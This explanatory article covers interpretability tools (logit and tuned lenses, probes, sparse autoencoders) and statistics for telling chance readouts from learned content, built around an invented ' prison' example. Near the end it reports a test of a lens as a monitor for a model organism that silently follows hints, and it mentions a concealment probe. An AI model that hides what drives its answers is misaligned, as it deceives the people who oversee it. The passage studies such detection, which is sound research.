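# Isolated outputs in probing studies: telling noise from learned content when a reading appears at one layer for one prompt

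## What a lens or probe reads, and what an isolated output could mean

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes a long series of vectors, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what information they carry. Some of their tools turn an activation into words. Others turn it into a score for a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether a sentence is true. Occasionally a tool returns something striking, such as the word "prison" or a high score for deception, at one layer of the model, for one prompt, and nowhere else. An isolated output may reflect something the model has learned and uses. It may also come from the tool, from the wording of the prompt, or from chance when someone has looked in hundreds of places. Telling which explanation is right takes several checks, all of which depend on exactly what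 the tools compute.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets people without a technical background look inside models. Each token has a numbered position, and the model keeps one vector, the residual stream, for each position.

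At the start this vector encodes little more than which token stands there. Each layer then adds to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself. *TriLens* (2026), a paper on detecting when models make things up, gives the update as

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where x_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what attention adds and m_ℓ is what the feed-forward network adds. The picture of one running vector per position that the layers only ever add to comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

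Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last position of a prompt can therefore carry information about the whole prompt, but the position of the second word can't carry any information about the tenth.

The final layer is followed by the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by W_U gives each token a score, and the model uses these scores to select its next token.

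### The logit lens

The vectors in the middle of the network have the same length as the final one, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the unembedding early. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, in *interpreting GPT*, and named the trick the logit lens ("logit" is the usual word for a raw score). Its formula is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

and it unpacks into five steps:

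1. Run the prompt through the model once and save h, the activation at the chosen layer and position.
2. Apply norm, the rescaling that the model itself applies just before its output.
3. Multiply by W_U. Each token v now has a score s_v, which is large when the vector points the same way as that token's row.
4. Apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: p_v = exp(s_v) / Σ_u exp(s_u).
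5. Sort the tokens. The top of the list is the readout.

Softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens, so a token's rank depends only on the scores. The procedure uses only existing parts of the model, so it requires no training.

One run of the procedure covers one layer at one position. Repeating it for every layer and position fills a grid, usually shown with the top token in each cell. The GPT-2 model in the original post has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many of the cells made sense. After the text "model with 175", earlier layers gave "million" and the final output was a comma (the actual next word was "billion"). After "an aut", an early layer gave "oreceptor" and the final output was "oregressive". A lens can therefore show words in the middle layers that the model never outputs, which is the main reason people use lenses.

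The logit lens happens to work on these models, but nothing guarantees that it will. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then produce gibberish. The likely reason this doesn't happen is the addition in the formula above, since a layer that adds a little to a vector tends to leave the old coordinates in place. The fit is still loose, though. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues called the logit lens "often brittle" and trained a correction for each layer. Other lenses have followed.

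A cell can usefully be read as the token the model would output if it had to stop at that layer. Lincroft and colleagues warn against taking more from it. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the output, and information the model relies on later may never reach the top of any list.

Probes and text-writing decoders raise the same problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. The researcher has to choose the labels beforehand, which is one reason the Bau Lab's course material gives for using lenses. A text-writing decoder is a language model that describes another model's activation in sentences, like the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026).

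### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A model has 40 layers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Someone gives it the prompt "The assistant answers every question and never leaves the building.", which is 20 tokens long with chat formatting. They apply a logit lens at every layer and position, 800 cells in all, and read the top few tokens in each. At layer 23, in the last position, " prison" ranks third. (The leading space is part of the token, as it is for most words in the middle of a sentence.) It isn't among the top few tokens in any other cell. They conclude that the model regards assistants as captives.

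The model's reply begins at the last position, so a lens reading there concerns what the model might be about to say. Researchers often read there on purpose, and *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority, takes its readings at that position. The absence of " prison" at positions before "never leaves the building" is not evidence either way, because nothing at those positions can depend on that phrase. Its absence from the other 39 layers at the last position is harder to explain.

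### What "noise" means here

Noise usually means that repeating a measurement gives a different number. Activations barely do this. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and got identical results down to the last bit, and it makes the same claim for a model's whole pass over a prompt. The exception comes from batching. A server handles several users' requests together, the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds things up, and rounding then produces small differences. Somebody who runs the invented prompt alone, on the same machine with the same software, will find " prison" in third place every single time. Running it again tests nothing. (Text-writing decoders are a partial exception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw each description at random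 from the decoder's probabilities, so one activation can get several different descriptions.)

The noise that matters is variation across choices that should make no difference to the claim. The finder's claim is about assistants, not about layer 23, the word "building", or the passages used to fit a lens. If " prison" appears or disappears when choices like these change, its presence in one cell is poor evidence about assistants.

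The best measurements of this kind of variation come from circuit discovery, the search for the components of a model that produce a given behaviour. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the circuit changed when they drew a new batch of examples from the same source, and also when they rephrased the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a case in which changing two settings of the search method, with the same model and task, produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. Neither study used a lens, so their numbers don't apply to lens readings, but there is no obvious reason why a word in one cell should be more stable than a whole circuit.

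Wu and colleagues trace the changes under rephrasing to the model itself, since prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. A reading that disappears when the prompt changes may therefore still have been a correct reading of something narrow. Such a reading can support the claim that the model connected this sentence with prisons, but not the general claim that the model regards assistants as captives.

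Stability isn't enough either, because a perfectly repeatable reading can still fail to support the claim based on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to emotional scenes in a dead fish. It distinguishes estimation error, where results shift with random seeds, datasets and settings, from a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. Its example of a mismatch is showing that a concept can be read from the activations and concluding that the network computes it.

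### Four explanations of an isolated output

Anthropic asked for an outside review of its paper on a newer lens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* predicts many false positives, "whether from errors of the method or our misinterpretation of it". Both errors are possible with " prison". The lens may have misread the activation, or it may have read the activation correctly and the person who found the word may still have misinterpreted it.

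If the lens is wrong, " prison" is an artefact of the readout. Training fits the unembedding only to final-layer vectors, not to those at layer 23. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, calls such readouts poorly calibrated, above all in early layers, and restricts its own analysis to the last ten layers. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found "weird nonsense like 'Garland'" in very early cells. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper under review, describes even the newer lens's readouts as noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Layer 23 of 40 is past the first third but well before the last ten layers, so its depth doesn't settle whether the reading is an artefact.

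If the lens is instead right, " prison" may be an echo of an idea in the prompt. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the lens list across a range of layers. Telling the model to ignore a topic also brought it up more often than giving no instruction did, and merely mentioning a concept could prime it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. The invented prompt never mentions a prison, but it does describe someone who never leaves a building. The citrus case suggests that an echo can be a related word the prompt never used, as "orange" was.

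The word could also come from a real but shallow association in the training data. In the review's example, as soon as a model reaches "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", it retrieves much of what it has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the text calls for either. A lens that shows "Chicago" there is correct, but the reading is no reason to conclude that the model has views about Chicago. A similar association may explain a finding from a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students. One participant, looking for gender stereotypes, gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of pairs such as "actor: actress", ending in "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably for "copilot". The "steward" reading may reflect a stereotype, or it may only reflect that pilots and stewards appear in the same sentences. The participant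 was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", which seems the right response to a single prompt.

Finally, the finder may be right that the model holds the content and uses it. There is good evidence that lenses can pick up such content. When the Anthropic team told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" showed up in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the part of the activation along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Over many such swaps in various categories, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

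For the invented case the explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Read the cell with another lens | Change the prompt | Push the activation away from " prison" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the readout | The word usually drops out | It comes and goes regardless of meaning, and turns up on unrelated prompts | Answers about assistants stay the same |
| Echo of the prompt | The word or a near-synonym stays | It stays if a lighthouse keeper replaces the assistant, and goes if "never leaves the building" goes | The model may retell this sentence differently; its answers to other prompts about assistants stay the same |
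| Shallow association | The word stays, probably with relatives such as " guard" | It stays even in "The assistant is free to leave the building", and is stronger for words that often occur near "prison" in training text | Little changes beyond the chance of the word itself |
| Content held and used | The word or a near-synonym stays | It appears for assistants in prompts that mention no building, and more strongly than for lighthouse keepers | The model describes the assistant's situation differently |

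These predictions usually hold, but not always. Lenses share the model's unembedding matrix, so a fault in that matrix can still affect the reading after a change of lens. More than one explanation can also apply to the same output, since an echo of "never leaves" may well come with associations with confinement learned from the training data.

The last column is the easiest to over-read. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a high logit-lens score as evidence about what an activation represents, and pairs it with interventions (changes to the activation) to test whether the model uses it. This is sound practice, but a successful intervention doesn't show that anything in the prompt justified the concept. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) fed models pure noise and still found a wide variety of meaningful concepts in the intermediate activations. Steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen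 direction, confirmed that these concepts worked as expected, so they were real parts of the model even though nothing in the input justified them.

No cell of the grid can also close the gap between the single word the lens returned and the finder's claim, which is a full sentence that makes a judgment about a subject. Finding " prison" near the top of a list is consistent with a model that represents the assistant as a captive. It is equally consistent with a model that has predicted that the text is the opening of a crime story, or one that is about to generate a statement that the building is not a prison.

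## How often a striking output appears by chance

The person who found " prison" looked through 800 cells and reported one. Before choosing among the four explanations, it helps to know how many striking words 800 cells would produce if the lens returned tokens at random. That number depends heavily on what the person had decided to look for beforehand.

### Counting the places searched

Suppose the finder read the top ten tokens in each cell. A striking word then had 800 × 10 = 8,000 slots to appear in. Suppose also that 300 of the 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have struck the finder as worth reporting: words about captivity, but also about lying, pain, killing and so on. If every token is equally likely to land in every slot, each slot holds a striking word with probability 300/150,000 = 0.002, and the grid should contain 8,000 × 0.002 = 16 of them. In general the expected number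 of hits is

E = N · k · w / V

where N is the number of cells, k the number of tokens read in each, w the number of words that would count as a hit and V the size of the vocabulary.

A researcher might count only the last position, because the model's answer begins there. That leaves 40 cells and 400 slots, with 0.8 hits expected by chance. If the slots are independent, the probability of at least one hit for a single prompt is 1 − 0.998^400, or about 55%.

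A chance match is much less likely if the researcher names the word beforehand. The chance that " prison" lands in the top ten of a given cell is 10/150,000, or 1 in 15,000.

| Settled before looking | Expected hits by chance |
|---|---|
| 300 words, anywhere in the grid | 16 |
| 300 words, last position only | 0.8 |
| 300 words, layer 23 at the last position | 0.02 |
| " prison", anywhere in the grid | 0.053 |
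| " prison", last position only | 0.0027 |
| " prison", layer 23 at the last position | 0.000067 (1 in 15,000) |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 240,000, and the same readout could appear in a report under either.

Layers aren't independent, and neighbouring ones often give similar lists. This doesn't affect the expected counts, because the expected total is the sum of the expectations for the separate slots, however those slots are related. But the 55% probability of at least one striking word holds only if the slots are independent. In the extreme case where all 40 layers at the last position show the same ten tokens, there are only ten separate chances of a striking word, and the probability of at least one falls to 1 − 0.998^10, about 2%. The average is still 0.8, because any striking word that appears will appear 40 times. Real models fall somewhere between independence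 and this extreme. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one hit is never larger than the expected number of hits, so a finder who had named " prison" before searching the whole grid would have had at most a 5.3% chance of seeing it.

The shakiest assumption is that all tokens are equally likely. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), the newer lens from Anthropic's paper. On GPT-2, both lenses add a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens of text, that amount correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. At the earliest layer, the logit lens gave the token that the model went on to predict a median rank of 43, which fell to 910 once the author subtracted the fixed amount. These are small, old models, but the result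 probably carries over, which would give common tokens an advantage everywhere in the grid. " prison" is an ordinary word in a vocabulary full of rare fragments, so its real odds at layer 23 are probably better than 1 in 15,000, but they have to be measured because no formula gives them.

### Choosing the word after seeing it

The bottom row of the table doesn't apply here, even though the finder's report names only one word and one cell, because the finder picked both after looking. If layer 31 had shown " escape", or an earlier position had shown " obey", the finder would have reported that instead.

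The finder also chooses which story to tell about the output. Suppose 30 tokens relate to captivity. If the finder had listed those 30 in advance, they could expect 1.6 chance hits in the grid and 0.08 at the last position, so " prison" at the last position would be mildly interesting. But if a story about deception, suffering, or a wish for power would have satisfied them equally well, they were in effect searching for the words from all of those stories. Ten stories of 30 words each bring the count back to 300.

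Choosing the rank cut-off after seeing the result can also make chance hits look rarer than they are. " prison" came third, and counting only the top three slots per cell lowers the expected number of chance hits from 16 to 4.8. The lower figure is fair only if a word in eighth place would have gone unreported.

The count should also include prompts that the finder tried and dropped. Twelve prompts of the same length would produce an average of 192 striking words by chance, even if the finder reports only one of the twelve grids.

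It's hard to write an unbiased list of 300 words after seeing the answer, because " prison" is bound to be on it and the words for stories nobody thought of won't be. A colleague who hasn't seen the readout could write the list instead. A better approach is to treat the first grid as exploration, write down " prison" and layer 23, and run a new test with both fixed. There is nothing wrong with exploring first, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which asks for strict statistics elsewhere, exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

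### The dead salmon

The warning about uncorrected searches comes from the dead-fish study mentioned earlier. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using analysis methods standard at the time, they found voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain, whose signal significantly predicted emotional situations. These methods tested each voxel separately, without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% cut-off, about one voxel in twenty passes by chance when there is no real effect.

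*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model from Google, using entirely random weights so that the model had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. They tested each pairing of a layer with a principal component (a direction along which the activations vary a lot). Several pairings showed correlations that were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they didn't expect those correlations to remain significant if they had.

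A lens grid is similar but has an extra problem. The salmon researchers tested one fixed question at every voxel, whereas the person who found " prison" was testing 300 questions at every cell.

### Three ways to correct for the search

All three corrections start from p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the observed one if the claimed content is absent.

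The **Bonferroni correction** divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 800 cells and a 5% rate, a cell counts only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/800, or 1 in 16,000. This keeps the chance of any false hit at or below 5%, however the cells depend on one another. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests is equivalent, and it reproduces the expected counts above. If the finder had named " prison" in advance, third place in a cell would have a p-value of 3/150,000, assuming all tokens are equally likely. Multiplying by 800 cells gives 0.016, which passes the 0.05 threshold, but multiplying by 300 words as well gives 4.8, which is no evidence.

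The Bonferroni correction works well for a handful of cells named in advance. On a full grid it is too strict, because it counts 40 similar layers as 40 separate tests.

**False-discovery-rate control.** Benjamini and Hochberg's method from 1995 limits the share of false hits among the hits reported, where Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, choose a tolerable share q, and find the largest i for which

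p_(i) ≤ i · q / m

The researcher then reports the i cells with the smallest p-values. With m = 800 and q = 0.1, a cell that is the only one with a small p-value needs a p-value of 0.1/800 or less, but if 40 cells have small p-values, the fortieth needs only 0.005 or less. On average, no more than a tenth of the reported cells will be false positives, though the method doesn't identify which ones. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation, the type of correlation that similar neighbouring layers produce.

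The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a researcher who screens a grid for candidates to follow up, but it has no advantage over Bonferroni for an isolated output. If only one of the grid's m p-values is small, its rank i is 1, so its threshold at false discovery rate q is q/m, the same as Bonferroni's for the same error rate.

**The permutation test on the largest value.** This fits a lens grid best. Boil each whole grid down to one number T, such as the best place that any listed word reaches in any cell, scored so that a better place gives a larger T. Compute it for the real prompt, then for B other prompts where the claim can't be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

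p = (1 + number of null values T_null ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

Suppose, in the invented example, that for 700 of 999 prompts about gardening and train timetables, a word from the list ranks third or higher somewhere in the grid. Then p = 701/1,000, so unrelated prompts usually produce a result at least as strong as " prison" in third place. T already includes the search over cells and words, so p needs no further correction for it. Similarity between layers needs no correction either, because the null grids come from the same model and have the same similarities.

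With B null prompts, the smallest p-value the formula can return is 1/(B + 1). Twenty null prompts are enough to get just below 0.05, but reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 1 in 16,000 for a single cell would take almost 16,000 of them.

A permutation test shuffles labels. With a set of prompts about assistants and a matched set about lighthouse keepers, a researcher can compute the difference in the score of " prison" at every cell and keep the largest difference, then shuffle which prompts count as "assistant" and repeat. Some layers give more variable readouts than others, and if those layers always supply the largest value, the test will miss a real effect at layer 23. Subtracting each cell's average across the shuffles and dividing by its spread across them makes the layers comparable.

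### Null baselines from prompts and words

The corrections are reliable only if the prompts used to calculate them are well chosen. A null baseline is the set of readouts that the same procedure gives in cases where the claimed content can't be present. Researchers can build one in several ways.

*Unrelated prompts* are the simplest baseline. Take 1,000 prompts of the same length and chat formatting that mention no assistants or confinement, and count how often " prison" reaches the top ten at layer 23 in the last position. If it does so 12 times (an invented number), its measured rate is 1.2%, which is 180 times the rate expected if all tokens were equally likely. This baseline catches tokens that a lens returns regardless of the input. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a clear case. Keeping only the largest 1% of the fitted J-lens's entries made it beat the logit lens at 7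 of 11 layers, as measured by the rank of the model's predicted token. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces.

But baseline prompts can be too unrelated to the prompt being studied. *A topic detector, not a lie detector* examines a probe for concealment on prompts that cross a set of guidelines. Prompts about China that had nothing to do with those guidelines produced 89% of the signal. Compared only with prompts about gardening, the probe would have appeared to work. The baseline for " prison" therefore also needs some prompts about people in buildings.

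*Shuffled prompts* test whether a reading depends on the meaning of the sentence or only on its words. The finder leaves the chat formatting in place, puts the words of "The assistant answers every question and never leaves the building" in random order, and reads the grid again for a few hundred orders. If " prison" keeps turning up, the separate words are enough to produce it, so the finder can't credit it to what the sentence means. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because scrambled text is unlike most of what the model trained on and the model may be processing it differently.

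*Control words* use the original grid and vary the word. Pick 100 tokens that are about as common as " prison", that also begin with a space and form one whole word, and that have nothing to do with the claim: " silver", " winter", " engine". Find the best place each of them reaches. If nine of the hundred do at least as well as " prison", the same formula gives p = 10/101, or about 0.1. This costs nothing, because the activations are already there, and matching on frequency removes the head start that common tokens have. It can't remove the prompt's own influence, since a sentence about a building favours " prison" over " winter" for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's view of assistants. (Probes have a counterpart, the control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels.)

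### The same architecture with random weights

A more drastic baseline is to repeat the whole procedure on a model with the same architecture but random weights. Any output that still appears can't be something the model learned, unless it comes from parts that were left unrandomised.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments of this kind, each using 100 randomised networks and the p-value formula above.

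The first test used film reviews again, this time with 1,000 sentences and the trained BERT. A probe for positive or negative sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer. But its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the randomised networks at any layer, although the gap grew towards the later layers. At a 5% cut-off, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. A probe can do well on a random network because the network still gives the word "awful" the same starting vector every time, and enough of that vector gets through the random layers for the probe to detect it. The probe can then learn which words go with bad reviews.

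For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain this information. Much of it is already in the token vectors before the first layer runs, and random layers pass it along.

In the third experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small open model, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. It was about 0.45 before the first layer and fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers raised it slightly above the starting value. By the end of the network, the difference between the trained and random networks was about 25 times the spread among the random ones, so it was certainly real. But it was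 small compared with the score from the token vectors alone, and a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with the whole score.

The usefulness of a randomised baseline for a lens depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising everything includes the unembedding, so the lens returns junk, and almost any trained model looks meaningful by comparison. If the researcher randomises only the layers and keeps the trained token vectors and unembedding, words in or near the prompt can still reach the readout, which gives a more useful baseline for " prison". A variant that takes less compute keeps the trained model unchanged and applies a random rotation to the activation at layer 23 before applying the lens. The rotated vector has the same length but no meaningful direction, so a few thousand rotations show which tokens the unembedding tends to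 rank highly even when the direction is meaningless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests "a low bar", and it is very low for " prison" because a random network has learned no word associations. If " prison" appears in the trained model and in none of the random ones, training contributed to it, but perhaps only by teaching the model to associate "never leaves the building" with prisons. An echo of the prompt would also pass. The comparison uses no other prompts, so it can't show that the reading is about assistants, and it doesn't measure the model's behaviour, so it can't show that the model uses the content. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model, where they exist, are a more demanding comparison because they have learned ordinary word associations but may not yet have learned the claimed content.

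### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

The most thorough work with random baselines concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

where the d_j are the directions and nearly all of the z_j are zero for any one activation. Each direction, with its strength z_j, goes by the name of a latent. Researchers collect the passages on which a latent is strongest and ask a language model to describe what they have in common, for instance "references to court cases". The description is a readout much like a lens's, and it can be just as striking.

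In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token vectors and unembedding kept
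- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that no word looked the same twice

For each autoencoder, they drew 100 latents and had Llama-3.1-70B describe each one. They showed the model passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. They scored these judgments by AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correctly marked passage above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. An uninformative description gives an AUC of 0.5.

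In the largest model, descriptions of latents from the randomised version scored about as well as those from the trained version. Only the noise control fell to near 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear difference.

Heap and colleagues found that the latents did differ in how widely their activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, which fits the idea that later layers handle more abstract content. In the randomised ones it mostly stayed low, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A description like "the word 'river'" is accurate and easy to verify for such a latent, but it gives almost no information about what the network learned. Every lens readout is also a single token, so the fact that a person can make sense of " prison"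 is very weak evidence that layer 23 computed anything.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used normal trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, which Heap and colleagues had randomised. They tested three baselines, training the rest of the autoencoder as usual. The first fixed the directions d_j at random values. The second did the same to the part that determines when each latent switches on. The third let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

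| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling because editing is an intervention, and people usually trust interventions to expose a bad readout. In the third baseline, a cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned, so the direction is only partly random.

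In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they could check the results against the true directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as they are in real models, the autoencoders rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but three of the four found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth found 43%. So a tool can do well on average and still be wrong about most individual directions, and anyone interpreting an isolated output is relying on a single direction.

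### A preregistered test of the J-lens

One reader tested the outside review's prediction of false positives and posted the result in the review's comments. The reader preregistered the test, fixing the procedure and the criterion for success before seeing the results, so neither could be chosen to fit them.

The reader used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model organism, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines as a language model trained to show undesired or unnatural behaviour. This model sometimes followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and the reader knew when it had. On held-out cases, the lens identified this behaviour with a score of 0.746, while a baseline that only weighted the words in the text by rarity scored 0.690. The difference of 0.056 was smaller than the margin the reader had set beforehand, so by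 their own criterion the lens had not proved better than the baseline.

They also built a null baseline. Each prompt with a hint was paired with a twin that had no hint but was given the same label. The twins had no hint to follow, so the lens should have detected nothing. It scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the reader described as chance.

The lens probably detected something in prompts without hints, but this depends on the measure, which the comment doesn't specify. The scores appear to be AUCs, for which chance is 0.5, and the whole interval lies above that. If they are plain accuracies instead, chance is the share of the more common label, which the comment doesn't give. A score of 0.591 would then be chance if about 59% of the cases had the same label.

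The lens may be picking up signs that a question is difficult. A model is more likely to take a hint on a question it can't answer by itself, and the twin contains the same question without the hint. The lens would then partly predict the inherited labels even with no hidden behaviour present. Its readings would reflect a real property of the question, but someone using it as a monitor would still get false alarms on hard questions. The lens's score on the twins also changes the baseline for the main result. Its 0.746 is 0.155 above the 0.591 it scores with no hint to follow, compared with 0.246 above 0.5.

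The reader also claims that the signal remained when they removed the model's written reasoning. The score was then 0.620, compared with 0.59 when they removed a random stretch of the same length. A difference of 0.03 is weak support for the claim, and 0.620 is well inside the interval for the twins.

All of these numbers come from one model organism. Szablewski and colleagues state in their paper's subtitle that the interpretability of model organisms "strongly depends on training methodology", so the same lens could work noticeably better or worse on a model trained differently to have the same habit.

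## How the choice of lens shapes the words that appear

A null baseline measures the false words of one particular lens, and another lens makes different mistakes. The person who found " prison" used a logit lens. Other lenses could have put something else in third place for the same activation, even though they all score a token v in nearly the same way:

s_v = w_v · norm(M_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Here h is the activation at layer ℓ, w_v is the token's row in the unembedding, M_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ is a fixed vector. The lenses differ in M_ℓ and b_ℓ, which stand in for the remaining layers.

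### The logit lens: one set of coordinates for every layer

The logit lens leaves h unchanged, so M_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero. This assumes that layer 23 stores a concept along the same direction as the final layer does. If it doesn't, the lens compares h with directions that mean something else at that depth, and the top-ranked words are close to arbitrary.

In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers a prompt with "red" after working out that the planet in question is Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in later layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea", along with the word "general". Someone looking for signs of military thinking might well report "general", even though they would ignore the fragments. Layer 23 of 40 is at 57.5% of the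 depth, just below that point, although the depth at which the logit lens becomes readable surely varies between models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens fails entirely on models such as BLOOM and OPT.

The false words that the logit lens produces tend to be rare. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and sorted the top token at each layer by how common it is in Wikipedia. Under the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the early layers. They write that this is likely because the group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a lens that fails to decode the activation will usually pick one of them.

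This is close to the assumption that every token is equally likely, which the earlier table of chance hits uses. It also limits how far the GPT-2 result about common tokens applies to other models. Llama models don't have the fixed amount that GPT-2 adds to each token's score, so common tokens may not have the same advantage in Llama models.

### The tuned lens: a map trained on the final prediction

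Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a separate M_ℓ and b_ℓ for each layer. Training adjusts them to reduce the KL divergence, Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v), between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q on ordinary text. The divergence is zero when the two match. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

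A lens trained to predict the model's output will show that output as soon as the activations make it predictable. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onward, while "Mars" appeared only lower down the list, in some layers. The model had probably not computed the colour by then, but the lens had learned which outputs usually follow activations of this kind.

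The Anthropic researchers measured this drawback on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model needed to reach its answer. In two of the sets, the next token at the reading position was a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost none of the unspoken words. In the invented example, the reply starts right after the last position, so a tuned lens would probably show likely openings such as " That" or " It". If " prison" were missing from its list, that would therefore be weak evidence against the finder. If " prison" did appear, it might only mean that the model was about to say it.

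The tuned lens sometimes shows words that the model isn't going to output. Gupta and colleagues had Llama3-8B label texts as positive or negative, and "neutral" ranked near the top in the middle layers, although it wasn't one of the options.

In early layers, the tuned lens's false words are mostly common tokens, unlike the logit lens's. For Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top readouts at the first layer, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early readouts differed from the final prediction. They conclude that the model itself begins with a statistical guess and refines it.

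The Anthropic researchers give a different explanation. In Sonnet 4.5's early layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from the fixed vector b_ℓ. On this account, the lens's output depends little on the activation and mostly reflects what usually comes next in text.

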